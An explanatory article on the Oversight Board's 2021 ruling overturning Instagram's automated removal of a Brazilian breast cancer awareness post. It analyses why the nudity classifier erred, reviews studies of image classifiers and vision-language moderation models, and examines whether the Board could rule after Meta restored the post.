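# The Oversight Board's 2021 ruling on a breast cancer post removed by an automated nudity classifier

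## The post, its removal and the ruling

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram showing symptoms of breast cancer. Software removed it as forbidden nudity, although the company's rules expressly allow uncovered nipples to raise awareness of the disease. On 28 January 2021 the Oversight Board, a body that reviews individual content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, overturned the removal, though the post was already back online. The Board also made nine recommendations, most of them about the company's automated removal of content and its obligations to the people whose content it removes.

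The company that owns Facebook and Instagram was itself called Facebook until 28 October 2021, when it announced its present name, Meta (Meta, 2021). Most documents from the time of the case use the older name.

### The picture

*Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Oversight Board's published ruling, contains the fullest description of the post. The post was a single image with a pink background, in keeping with "Pink October", an international breast cancer awareness campaign popular in Brazil. Its Portuguese title presented it as a guide to the signs of breast cancer, and the name of the disease appeared at the top left. Eight photographs within the image showed symptoms, each with a short label underneath, such as "ripples", "clusters" or "wounds". Five showed uncovered female nipples. In the other three, the nipples were out of shot or covered by a hand.

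The user added no caption, so all the words explaining the photographs were text overlay, meaning text that is part of the image itself. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* described a user who posted eight images, but the Board described one picture containing eight photographs. The user told the Board that the post was part of the national campaign and showed some of the main signs of breast cancer, which people need to know for early detection.

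### Two sets of rules

Instagram had its own content rules, the Community Guidelines, which were shorter than Facebook's detailed Community Standards. Meta told the Board that the Community Standards also apply on Instagram, so both sets of rules covered the Brazilian post, but they differed on breast cancer.

The relevant Community Standard covers adult nudity and sexual activity. Meta said it restricts such content because some people may be sensitive to it and because the restriction helps to prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage images. The standard forbids images of real nude adults, and its definition of nudity includes "uncovered female nipples except in the context of", among other things, "health-related situations (for example, post-mastectomy, breast cancer awareness […])", which is the health exception. The standard also allows consensual adult nudity more generally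 when the user makes clear that its purpose is to raise awareness of a cause, or is educational or medical.

Instagram's Community Guidelines differed from the Community Standard on nudity. The short version of the Guidelines banned nudity without qualification. The long version banned some photographs of female nipples but allowed photographs of post-mastectomy scarring and women actively breastfeeding, and it did not mention breast cancer awareness. The Guidelines linked to the Community Standard but did not explain how the two texts related or which took precedence. When Meta removed the post, it cited only the Guidelines to the user.

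### What the software did

The post was removed by a classifier, a machine learning model that estimates how likely content is to belong to a category, in this case prohibited nudity. In *2020-004-IG-UA*, its page on the case, Meta explained that its models learn from a large set of examples that content reviewers have confirmed as either violating or not violating its policies. The model then predicts whether a new post violates them. It is not given a written list of exceptions to apply.

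Meta uses these predictions in two ways. In automated detection, software flags a post and queues it for a human reviewer, who decides what happens to it. In automated enforcement, the software itself decides that the post breaks a rule and removes it. When a post is wrongly flagged, a reviewer can still notice the words "breast cancer", apply the health exception and leave the post up, but when the software wrongly removes a post, the user has to object.

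Meta told the Board that both the detection and the original removal of the Brazilian post were entirely automatic. The Board wrote that the software had removed the post by mistake because it failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese, but Meta denied that this was the reason.

### From removal to ruling

The Board said only that the removal took place in October 2020. The user appealed to Meta without success and then to the Board, which had begun accepting appeals from users that month. The Oversight Board (2020) announced the first six cases it would hear on 1 December, by which time it had received more than 20,000. Five of the six came from users and one from Meta. The Board said it gave priority to cases that could affect many users, mattered greatly to public discourse or raised important questions about Meta's policies.

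Meta restored the post at about the same time. The Board placed the restoration in early December, after it had selected the case and assigned it to a panel. Facebook's notice, *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), dates from the morning of 1 December and already describes the post as reinstated, so Meta had restored it by then. This was late for the user, since Pink October had ended a month before. Meta then argued that the Board should drop the case because nothing remained in dispute, and the Board refused.

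Members of the public had one week to comment. The Board considered 24 comments: 11 from the United States and Canada, eight from Europe and five from Latin America and the Caribbean. Some dealt with the role of awareness in early diagnosis. Others criticised the different treatment of male and female nipples, or the tendency of automated moderation to remove too much.

On 28 January 2021 the Oversight Board published its first five decisions, overturning Meta's decision in four cases and upholding it in one. In the breast cancer case it found that the post fell "squarely within the health-related exception", as Meta had already accepted. It went further than Meta by finding that the removal also violated the company's stated values and international human rights standards on freedom of expression.

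Meta answered the recommendations on 25 February. On the day of the ruling, Bickert, then the company's vice president for content policy, had warned in *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* that some answers would take longer than the 30 days allowed. She gave the example of letting users appeal AI decisions to a human reviewer, which she considered a major operational and product change.

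### Whether a person ever looked at the appeal

The decision does not establish whether any human reviewed the post before the Board intervened.

A classifier detected and removed the post, and the user appealed to Meta. According to the Oversight Board, Meta learned of its error only after the Board's process brought the post to its attention, so the appeal had not corrected the mistake. A reviewer might have looked at the picture and wrongly confirmed the removal, or Meta might have closed the appeal without anyone looking at it.

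The Board did not choose between these. It noted Meta's public statements that the company could not always offer an appeal while COVID-19 reduced its review capacity, and that not every appeal receives human review. Its conclusions were conditional. It was concerned that the post had been removed "potentially without human review or appeal", and it found that Meta had failed to respect the user's right to a remedy "if there was no appeal". That last condition seems inconsistent with the Board's plain statement that the user did appeal. The Board most likely meant an appeal to a human reviewer, though it did not say so.

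Meta could presumably have said whether a human reviewed the appeal. Instead, it told the Board that neither the automated removal nor the presence or absence of human review was relevant, and that the Board should look at the outcome of enforcement, not the method. In the decision's summary, the Board wrote that the wrongful removal "indicates the lack of proper human oversight", a stronger claim than it made in its analysis. The evidence supports this claim for the removal itself, but for the appeal it remains an inference.

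### What the Board can order and what it can only advise

Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, who examined how the Board tracks Meta's follow-up, describe the Board as an "experimental governance body" that Meta created in 2020. The Board is funded through a trust that Meta set up. Facebook wrote in *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020) that the trust was meant to safeguard the Board's financial and decision-making independence from the company. The trustees oversee the Board's finances and administration but do not select or decide cases.

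Critics did not think this made the Board independent. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of academics, researchers and civil rights leaders, called the Board "oversight theatre" in a statement quoted by Engadget. The group objected that the Board's members were hand-picked and well paid, and that it could examine only specific cases, not the platforms' deeper flaws.

A panel of five members prepares each decision, and at least one member comes from the region the content concerns. A majority of the whole Board must then agree. The decision has two parts with very different force.

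The content decision on whether the post stays up is binding, and Meta has seven days to carry it out. Meta also committed to applying the decision to "identical content with parallel context" where it could. Bickert said this meant the same image shared with similar sentiment in a similar setting. A post that used the same image to make the opposite point would not qualify.

The board's recommendations concern Meta's rules and systems. Meta must respond to them publicly but does not have to follow them. In 2021 it had 30 days to respond. By August 2026 it had 60 days, according to its public tracker, *Oversight Board recommendations*.

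The binding part of the ruling had little practical effect because the post was already back up, and Facebook wrote on the day of the ruling that it would take no further action on it. That left other copies of the picture, and by 25 February the company had started a process to keep identical content online. The case is a very clear example of what the legal scholar Douek (2021) argues in *The Oversight Board Moment You Should’ve Been Waiting For*, that the Board's binding authority is extremely limited, so whether it contributes anything to content moderation depends mostly on how the company responds to its voluntary recommendations.

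### The nine recommendations

The Oversight Board made six recommendations on automation, notice and remedy, and three on Instagram's Community Guidelines. It asked Meta to carry them out without undermining content moderators' right to health during the pandemic. The Board numbered them 1 to 9 in a later table of recommendations and noted several places where Meta's numbers differ.

| Board's number | Subject | What the Board asked Meta to do | Meta's number |
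|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text overlay | Improve automated detection of images with text overlay, so that it does not wrongly flag posts about breast cancer symptoms for review | 1 |
| 2 | Rule notice | Always tell users why it acted against their content, including the specific rule within the Community Standard | 3, in different words |
| 3 | Automation notice | Tell users when automation acted against their content, and explain accessibly what that means | 5 |
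| 4 | Human appeal | Let users appeal automated decisions under the adult nudity standard to a human; use the separate standards on sexual exploitation against exploitation, without over-enforcing the nudity rule, and offer appeals there too | 4, shortened |
| 5 | Audit | Continuously analyse a statistically representative sample of automated removals, to reverse mistakes and learn from them | None at first; later part of 1 |
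| 6 | Error data | Publish the number of automated removals under each Community Standard, and the proportion that human review later reversed | 6, without the breakdown by standard |
| 7 | Short Guidelines text | Make clear that the ban on adult nudity is not absolute | None at first; later a separate entry |
| 8 | Long Guidelines text | Make clear that users may show female nipples to raise breast cancer awareness | 2 |
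| 9 | Precedence | Explain that the Community Standards govern how to read the Guidelines and prevail where the two conflict | 2 |

In its detailed response of 25 February, Facebook set out six unnumbered items that did not match this list one to one. The numbers came from the company's Transparency Center, the website where it publishes its policies and enforcement data. Facebook (2021) used them in its first quarterly update on the Board that July and explained in a footnote that it had assigned them itself. It had merged the item on the long Guidelines text with the one on precedence, and the audit and the short Guidelines text had no entries of their own. By August 2026 Meta had added the short text as a seventh entry, but the audit still had no entry.

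Meta's version changed some of the content as well as the numbers. The Board wanted users to learn the specific rule behind a removal. Meta mentioned only clarity about how the Guidelines relate to the Community Standards, which a notice could provide without telling users which rule they had broken. Meta also omitted the Board's request to address sexual exploitation under the rules written for it from the human appeal item.

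The Board's recommendation on text overlay is loosely worded. It concerns posts that software wrongly flags for review, which is a detection error, but the harm in this case came from enforcement. Meta noticed this distinction and replied that it wanted to avoid both errors, prioritizing the prevention of wrongful removals.

The totals also differ between sources. On the day of the ruling, the Board announced nine policy recommendations across all five decisions, but these are not the same nine as in this case. In *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations*, Clegg (2021), the company's vice president for global affairs, counted 17 areas for improvement across the first cases and committed the company to action on 11. Meta reported that it would act on three of the six items from the breast cancer case and was still assessing the other three. In the July update,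 however, Facebook listed four of the six as earlier commitments and two as under assessment. The human appeal item may account for the difference, since the company's February reply to it promised little beyond continued assessment.

The Board and Meta number the recommendations differently. "Recommendation 3" concerns the automation notice in the Board's list and the relationship between two rulebooks in Meta's, so it is safer to refer to each recommendation by its subject.

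## Why the classifier removed a post the rules allowed

The classifier correctly detected uncovered female nipples in the Brazilian post but wrongly treated the post as one that Meta's rules forbid. These are separate predictions, and the Board and Meta disagreed about why the second was wrong.

### Nudity and prohibited nudity

A model trained on enough labelled photographs can usually tell whether a new one shows an uncovered nipple, because the evidence is in the pixels. But whether the rules forbid the photograph depends on why someone posted it, which the pixels may not show. The same close-up of a breast with dimpled skin could appear in a guide to cancer symptoms or on an account that sells pornography.

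*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models apply moderation rules, breaks down the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into small rules of three types. Content rules concern what the image or text shows. Context rules concern the setting in which the platform judges it, such as an age restriction, and justification rules concern its purpose. The paper identifies 31 places where one rule overrides another, and in 30 of them a justification rule overrides a content rule. The health exception has this structure, because breast cancer awareness is a justification that overrides the content rule against uncovered female nipples.

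In terms of probability, a post breaks the nudity rule if it shows nudity and no exception applies:

P(violation) = P(nudity) × P(no exception, given nudity)

For the Brazilian post, P(nudity) was correctly close to 1, so the result depended on the other factor, the probability that the nudity broke the rules. Software with no usable evidence of a post's purpose can do no better than use the average for all the nudity in its training data, and that average is high if most of that nudity broke the rules.

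The Oversight Board wrote that the classifier was "trained to identify nudity in photos", whereas Meta said that its models predict whether a post violates its policies. If the classifier only detected nudity, it worked correctly on this post, and the fault lies with whoever connected its output to automatic removal. If it predicted violations, it made an error, because its training included reviewers' decisions about permitted nudity. Meta's description is the more direct evidence, since Meta built the system, and the Board's wording may be shorthand.

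Pixels can still give some hints about an image's purpose. The layout of the Brazilian picture was more typical of a health leaflet than of pornography. A model trained on enough leaflets could learn to associate this layout with permitted nudity, even without using the text.

### From a picture to a removal

Meta's public account of the case doesn't include the classifier's score, threshold or design, but Meta's statements are consistent with the general sequence of steps in other image classifiers.

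An image model first converts the post's pixels into a long list of numbers that represent features such as shapes, colours and exposed skin. Text-recognition software can extract words from the picture, and a caption, if there is one, supplies more. The Brazilian post's only words were overlaid on the picture.

The classifier then combines these signals into a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break the rules.

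Next, software compares the score with a threshold. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) gives this step as a formula: the output is 1 if C(I) > th and 0 otherwise, where C(I) is the score for image I and th is the threshold. ("NSFW" means "not safe for work", internet shorthand for sexual or otherwise offensive material.) Two of the three classifiers audited in the paper flagged an image when the relevant score was above 0.7.

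A platform that removes some posts automatically and sends others to reviewers needs two score thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that software removes every post scoring above 0.95, queues posts scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 for a reviewer, and takes no action on the rest. An awareness post that scores 0.70 then reaches a reviewer who can apply the health exception, but the software removes one that scores 0.97 before a reviewer sees it.

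Meta wrote that it typically launches automated removal only when the technology is at least as accurate as content reviewers. It also promised to use more manual review when it was less sure of its automation. Both statements suggest that Meta reserves automated removal for posts with high scores. If Instagram worked that way in October 2020, the Brazilian post must have scored above the removal threshold, so the classifier made a high-confidence error. Sending uncertain cases to reviewers would not have saved the post, because its score was too high to count as uncertain. Meta would have needed either a higher removal threshold or a model that gave the post a lower score.

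### Two explanations for the error

The Board stated as fact that the software had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for breast cancer, but gave no source. Elsewhere in the decision, it reported Meta's account that the automated process "failed to determine" that the post had clear educational or medical purposes. That account does not mention words. The Board may have had further information from Meta, or it may have inferred from the post's removal that the software had missed the words.

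When Meta denied in February 2021 that the words were the cause, it offered two other reasons.

One reason was that Instagram has far fewer posts about breast cancer than posts with prohibited nudity, so the classifier has fewer breast cancer posts to learn from and may classify them less accurately.

Another problem was evasion. Meta said it had observed people mentioning "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" to confuse or get past its systems, so it could not train the software to ignore everything that contains the phrase "breast cancer".

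The evasion argument is plausible, since people who want to post pornography have an obvious reason to use the wording of a known exception. But Meta gave no figures for how often this happens, in which languages, or how many evasive posts there are compared with genuine ones. Meta was also arguing against leaving up every post that contains a particular phrase, which the Board did not ask for in its recommendation on text overlay.

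Part of the dispute may come from the word "recognise". The text-recognition software might have failed to extract the letters from the picture. It might have extracted "câncer de mama", the Portuguese for breast cancer, but the classifier failed to interpret it because most of its relevant examples were in English. Or the classifier might have linked the words to breast cancer but given them too little weight against five visible nipples. The Board's statement fits either of the first two explanations. Meta denied that failing to recognise the words caused the removal, but it never said that the software had read the title. Its reply quoted the phrase only in English and did not discuss Portuguese.

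### What would tell the explanations apart

If the software could not read the words in the image, the form and language of the text should matter a great deal. The post might have stayed up with an English title, assuming the software handled English better, or with the Portuguese title typed as an ordinary caption, which needs no text recognition. Wrongful removals of awareness posts would then be concentrated among images with overlaid text and in languages the system handled badly, and better text recognition would reduce them.

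If the classifier removed the post because its training data contained too few awareness posts, it should make errors on a much wider range of posts than poor text recognition would explain. An English title or a typed caption would help little, because the model would not have learned what awareness posts have in common. The model should also make errors on other rare kinds of permitted nudity, such as photographs of mastectomy scars. Adding awareness posts to the training data should reduce the errors even if text recognition stays the same.

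If evasion was the main problem, adding "breast cancer" to a nude photograph should barely change its score. The score could even rise if the phrase had appeared more often in prohibited posts than in permitted ones. More examples would help only if something other than the phrase distinguished genuine posts from imitations.

These explanations can all be true. A classifier may process Portuguese text poorly, have been trained on few awareness posts, and have learned from posts meant to evade detection that the English phrase is unreliable.

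Meta could have investigated this fairly easily. It could have run the original picture and three variants through the October 2020 classifier, one with the title deleted, one with it translated into English and one with it typed as a caption instead, and compared the scores. It could also have checked what text its text-recognition software extracted. Outside researchers cannot run these tests, because posting variants on Instagram would show them which ones were removed but not the scores, and Meta has since changed the system. Facebook reported in July 2021 that it had launched keyword-based improvements, which suggests that the earlier system could have made more use of words, though it does not show that the system had failed to read this title.

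### An invented population of a million posts

The numbers in this example are invented to show how scarcity and evasion work. They are not estimates of how common either was on Instagram.

Suppose 1,000,000 posts show female nipples. Of these, 2,000 are breast cancer awareness posts, which the rules allow, and the other 998,000 break the rules. A system that removes all 1,000,000 posts is 99.8% accurate, even though it wrongly removes every awareness post.

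This affects Meta's test for launching automated removal, which required software to be at least as accurate as human reviewers. If reviewers decided 99% of the same million posts correctly, software that removed every post would be more accurate and would pass, even though it could not apply the health exception. Meta did not say whether it measured accuracy separately for permitted nudity. If it measured accuracy only over all nudity, the test could not have revealed the problem.

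The scarcity of awareness posts makes them hard for a model to learn. At the same proportions, a random training sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 20 of them, in all languages combined. A model trained to minimise its total errors would improve very little by classifying those 20 correctly. Engineers can correct for this by deliberately collecting more awareness posts, and Meta committed in its reply to sampling more training data.

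Suppose that all 2,000 awareness posts contain the phrase "breast cancer" and that 10,000 of the violating posts contain it too, because the people posting them hope to evade removal. Meta could exempt every post with the phrase or send all 12,000 to reviewers.

| Policy | Awareness posts removed | Violating posts left up | Posts sent to reviewers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
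| Remove everything | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Exempt posts with the phrase | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Review posts with the phrase, remove the rest | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 100%, if reviewers make no mistakes |

Exempting the phrase saves every awareness post but leaves up five violating posts for each one it saves. It is less accurate overall than removing everything, and would probably get worse as more people learned that the phrase worked. On these numbers, Meta was right to reject a blanket exemption.

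Human review avoids this trade-off but takes labour. If each post takes a minute, 12,000 posts take 200 hours, though reviewers handle only 1.2% of all posts. With an error rate of 5%, they would leave up 500 violating posts and remove 100 awareness posts, compared with all 2,000 under blanket removal. The whole system would still be 99.94% accurate.

The phrase is also still useful evidence despite the evasion. Ignoring the text, the chance that a post is an awareness post is 2,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.2%. Among posts with the phrase, the chance is 2,000 in 12,000, or about 17%. A model that used this information properly would lower its estimate of a violation from 99.8% to about 83%. With the illustrative thresholds of 0.95 for removal and 0.60 for review, the post would go to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically.

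Evasion would justify automatic removal at a threshold of 0.95 only if more than 38,000 violating posts contained the phrase, or 19 for every genuine awareness post. Instagram may have had that much evasion in 2020, but Meta published no data that would show whether it did. Without that data, evasion explains why the phrase could not guarantee that a post stayed up, but not why the phrase failed to get the post sent to a reviewer.

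The outcome also depends on how well the software reads text in images. If it detects the phrase in only 60% of awareness posts, because the rest have small lettering, decorative type or a language it handles badly, only 1,200 of them reach reviewers and it removes the other 800 automatically. Improving the detection of text overlay, as the Board recommended, would therefore be worthwhile even if Meta was entirely right about evasion.

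### Tests of image classifiers

None of the independent tests described here used Meta's classifier, so they can show whether similar systems often make this kind of error, but not what caused it in the Brazilian case.

The closest match to the Brazilian post comes from *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), a Guardian investigation by Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann. They ran hundreds of photographs of men and women through image-analysis tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold to other businesses. The subjects were in underwear, exercising, or undergoing medical tests with partial nudity. The medical images included US National Cancer Institute pictures of a clinical breast examination. Google's tool gave one of these its highest score for "raciness", meaning sexual suggestiveness. Microsoft's tool rated it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit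 nudity".

Amazon's label arguably describes the picture correctly. Amazon told the newspaper that its service returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and does not determine whether content is appropriate. A platform that removed everything with this label would wrongly treat all nudity as prohibited. Microsoft's label is itself wrong, because it describes a medical demonstration as sexual.

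Mauro also tested Microsoft's tool on himself. It gave him a raciness score below 22% when he was bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was held next to him. Putting on more clothing raised the score, so the tool was evidently responding to an object that often appears in sexual photographs rather than to how much of the body was visible.

The Guardian's investigation was journalism, not a controlled study. The journalists chose the photographs themselves and did not report an error rate for medical images. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, disputed the wider conclusion about bias, saying that initial results did not suggest disproportionately more false positives for women. Meta declined to comment. Still, three separate commercial tools labeled a picture of a cancer examination as sexual or explicit, which makes it unlikely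 that the Brazilian removal was a one-off error.

Leu and colleagues measured error rates more systematically. They tested three image-only classifiers that AI developers had used to filter training data or generated pictures. The first was a conventional image-recognition network that sorted pictures into five categories, including pornography. The second fed the output of a general image model into a small network trained on about 242,000 examples, and the third compared pictures with 17 undisclosed concepts. They ran all three on 22,734 ordinary photographs of people from two public collections, plus 11,685 pictures without people as a control. None of the photographs was unsafe, so every flag was an error.

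The classifier with the small trained network performed worst. It wrongly flagged one picture in the control set, 2.1% of the pictures in one collection of photos of people, and 7.5% in the other. In the second collection, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.66% of those of men. When the researchers mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the score, they found that this classifier relied heavily on women's faces. The classifier based on 17 concepts wrongly flagged pictures of sausages and doughnuts.

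A model can evidently learn features that tend to accompany sexual images without learning what makes an image acceptable. But this audit included no category of medical images. It also did not measure how much unsafe material the classifiers missed, because the researchers lacked reliable datasets and had ethical concerns about downloading and possessing it. A classifier with fewer false positives might also miss more pornography.

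Art is a closer parallel to medical images, since a painting can contain real nudity that a platform permits because of its purpose. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three classifiers on artistic nudity. Each classifier wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of images in a collection of contemporary censored art, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of those from WikiArt, an online art collection. Riccio and colleagues found the limitations especially clear when classifiers used only visual information, and proposed combining images with text.

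The image-only classifiers had no text recognition and made similar mistakes, so the Brazilian removal can be explained without a failure to read the title. This partly supports Meta's denial in its dispute with the Board. It does not show that Meta's system read the title, and the results of Riccio and colleagues suggest that words can help.

### Tests of models that read images and text together

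By 2026 researchers were testing vision-language models, which process images and text together and can follow written instructions. These models can take the policy itself as input, including its exceptions, whereas the classifier in the Brazilian case learned only from examples.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested foundation models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled every post themselves under Bluesky's rules, then compared the models' decisions with those labels and with Bluesky's actual moderation. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged that 2.7% broke the rules.

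Gemini 3.5, the best model on the random posts, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 and 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system. Majumdar and colleagues present this as a large improvement, and it is one for finding harmful posts, but Gemini 3.5 carries a greater risk of wrongful removal because 45% of the posts it flagged were permitted. Bluesky's system missed most violations, but every post it flagged in this sample broke the rules, a precision of 1.00. The sample contained fewer than 30 violating posts, so these figures are all rough estimates.

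Adding detailed policy text, including exceptions, to a bare list of prohibited categories roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and improved their F1 scores by up to 25%.

Specialised safety models performed poorly. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect a fixed list of harms, flagged 15.3% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities, governments and charities, although the researchers had judged none of those posts to be violations. The figure fell to 4.5% when its instructions included Bluesky's policy, but the general-purpose model Llama Guard was built from flagged only 2.0%. Training a model to detect harm can evidently make it more likely to flag harmless posts. The study does not report separate results for health posts or images of breasts.

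Lu and colleagues tested whether ten models could tell which rules applied to 2,166 combinations of image and text, of which 666 concerned nudity or sexualised content. They scored the models out of 100 on content rules, which concern what a post contains, and on justification rules, which concern purposes that might make it acceptable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 on content rules and 67.4 on justification rules. The gap was much wider for LLaVAGuard-7B, a model specialised in safety, which had the highest score on content rules, 83.7, but scored only 35.9 on justification rules.

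The researchers then took cases that nobody could decide without more information and added an audience and a purpose. They kept the image, text and policy the same and varied the added context. A model passed a case only if it reached the correct outcome under every context. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed 35.4% of cases. Two human experts averaged 84.2% on a smaller subset.

Models also often failed to detect missing context. Among nudity cases that needed more context, GPT-5.4 detected this in 14.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 33.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.4%. InternVL3.5-8B detected it in 94.0%, but correctly identified only 43.6% of the cases that already contained enough information. A platform that used InternVL3.5-8B to decide which posts needed human review would send reviewers many posts unnecessarily. With the other three models, many posts that needed human judgment would never reach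 a reviewer.

Giving the models an explicit breakdown of the rules produced inconsistent gains of at most 5.5 points on this task, and GPT-5.4 got worse. Detailed policies had a more encouraging effect in the Bluesky study, but the tasks differ. Majumdar and colleagues measured whether models flagged the right posts, while Lu and colleagues measured whether models knew when a decision was possible.

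Neither study comes close to testing the health exception directly. Only five of the 628 contexts added to Lu and colleagues' nudity cases specified a medical purpose, far too few to estimate how often current models would remove a guide to breast cancer symptoms. A proper test would need many such guides in several languages, some with the words in the picture and others with the words in the caption, along with prohibited images that use the same words as a disguise.

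## Whether the Board could rule after the post was restored

By the time the Board considered the Brazilian case, Meta had already restored the post to Instagram and admitted its mistake. Meta argued that this left the Board nothing to decide. If the Board had agreed, it would not have made its nine recommendations.

### Meta's argument

Meta relied on a clause in the charter, the Board's founding document. The clause lets people request a review when they "disagree with the outcome of Facebook's decision and have exhausted appeals", meaning the appeals available inside the company. From the Oversight Board's account of Meta's filings, the argument went roughly like this:

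1. The Board can hear a case only if the user and Meta disagree about the outcome.
2. The outcome at issue was whether the post should be on Instagram.
3. Meta had restored the post, so both sides now agreed that it should be there.
4. The case was therefore moot, the legal term for a dispute that has ended before anyone rules on it.

Meta's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the disagreement must last until the Board decides. Without it, restoring the post does not affect whether the Board can rule, because the user and Meta clearly disagreed when the user appealed. Meta did not invoke the other exclusions in the bylaws, the Board's procedural rules, which cover certain types of content and cases where a ruling could break the law.

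Meta took a different position in public. In Facebook's notice of 1 December 2020, which already described the post as reinstated, the company said that it continued to "welcome the board's review of this case" and that any decision on the content would be binding. Although a company can welcome scrutiny and still think a case falls outside the rules, the notice did not mention any such doubt, or that Meta's filings asked the Board not to rule.

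### When the user and Meta had to disagree

The Board interpreted the clause as requiring disagreement only when the user exhausts Meta's internal appeals. That moment is easy to identify because, as Facebook explained in October 2020, people who exhausted their appeals would receive a reference number to take to the Board's website. The Brazilian user reached that point while the post was still down.

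The charter's wording favours the Board because it makes disagreement a condition for when "a request for review can be submitted" but does not require the disagreement to continue afterwards. In the February 2023 text, published by the Oversight Board (2023), the next paragraph lets the Board choose which requests to review and directs it towards cases with the most potential to guide future decisions and policies. Meta's admission of an error does not necessarily reduce that potential.

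Meta could have found better support in another clause, which denies the Board any powers the charter does not expressly define. No clause expressly lets the Board continue after Meta has conceded. Lorenzo Gradoni discusses this restriction in *Constitutional Review via Facebook's Oversight Board* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) and compares the breast cancer ruling to *Marbury v Madison*. In that 1803 case, the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down unconstitutional laws, although the constitution did not expressly grant it. Gradoni thinks the Board had the harder task, because the US constitution's drafters were less careful to rule out implied powers.

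His comparison mostly concerns the Board judging Meta's rules and software against human rights law, which is a much larger step than refusing to drop a case. The Board did not need an implied power to resolve mootness, because the charter expressly lets it decide on content "properly brought" to it, and this user had met the conditions for bringing the post.

Other commentators doubted that court comparisons helped. An earlier article on Verfassungsblog (2021) rejected the *Marbury* parallel because the Board is not a real court. Schulz (2021), in *What Do the Facebook Oversight Board’s First Decisions Actually Say?*, contrasted the Board with US federal courts, which require a dispute to be unresolved, and called the Board's mootness rules "somewhat relaxed". The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because federal courts can still hear a case when a defendant stops the disputed conduct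 after being sued but could easily resume it, an exception known as voluntary cessation. Meta's position was similar, since restoring one picture did not stop the software from removing others.

### Who would control the Board's cases

The Board's argument from independence does not depend on the wording of the clause. If Meta could end a case by correcting an error the Board had pointed out, the Board would become one more stage of Meta's appeals process, and Meta could keep cases away from it. Douek (2021), in *The Facebook Oversight Board's First Decisions*, described the ruling as a strong assertion of the Board's power to decide its own jurisdiction. She warned that Meta could otherwise moot any case it did not want decided.

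"Any case" is probably too broad, because Meta could escape a ruling only by restoring the post, even if it wanted the post removed. But it would have little reason to keep a post down when nobody at the company wanted to defend the removal, as with a guide to breast cancer symptoms. The Board would still hear disputes about what the rules should be, but it would rarely hear cases in which Meta had failed to apply them.

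Later figures suggest how many cases were at stake. By February 2023 Meta had reversed itself around 80 times after the Board shortlisted a case, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. When the Board published its first short rulings on such reversals later that year, it put the number at around 100. Eighty reversals in the 28 months since the Board opened to users is about 34 a year, close to the "few dozen" cases a year that Douek expected the Board to take in total. The Board would not have selected every shortlisted case, and the figures don't show that Meta was dodging rulings, since a second look at a difficult removal will often reveal an honest mistake. On Meta's interpretation, though, a reversal would end the case whatever the motive.

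The Board did not have complete control over its cases either. Another case from its first group ended early because a user deleted the post to which the disputed content was attached, and the Board announced that it could no longer view or rule on the content. Verfassungsblog (2020) raised the concern that individual users could influence the Board's work this way. The Board's test of disagreement at the time of the last appeal does not explain why that case ended and the Brazilian one continued. A more likely explanation is that the Board's basic power is to allow or remove content, and in the other case no content was left.

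### What restoring the post could not repair

The Board found that "irreversible harm" had occurred, because Pink October was over when Meta restored the post in early December. Schulz, who quoted the phrase as "irreparable harm", called it "a bit of hyperbole".

The Board was right that restoring the post could not undo its absence during October. The harm this did is harder to judge, because the ruling contains no figures for how many people would have seen the post, and the symptoms of breast cancer are just as worth knowing in other months. The Board also wrote that the post was down for the "entire" campaign. That would be true only if the user posted it at the very start of October and the software removed it almost immediately, but the ruling gives no dates within the month.

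The lost campaign is also a weak reason for continuing the case, because the Board could not make up for that loss. It cannot award damages, and its process was too slow to help a post tied to a single month. It announced the case on 1 December and had 90 days to decide. Only a working appeal inside Meta could have restored the post in time. But the lost month does weaken Meta's claim that nothing remained in dispute, because restoring the post did not undo the user's loss.

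The Board could still give the user an explanation. It held that the user had a right to be heard and to receive "a fully reasoned decision", and discussed this under Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers the right to an effective remedy. The reasoning is partly circular, because the Board derived the user's right from its own selection of the case while Meta was disputing whether it could keep the case. The covenant is also a treaty between states, and the Board applied it to Meta through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework for companies.

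In its December notice, Facebook admitted an error but gave no cause. The Board disclosed in its ruling that the removal was entirely automatic. Facebook had asked the Board to judge only the outcome. The Board said a full hearing also let it advise on the automation, because when software does all the enforcement, the content policies are in effect part of the code.

### Copies of the same picture

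Unlike Meta's voluntary restoration of a single post, a ruling can also protect other people's posts, because Meta must apply it to "identical content with parallel context" where it can.

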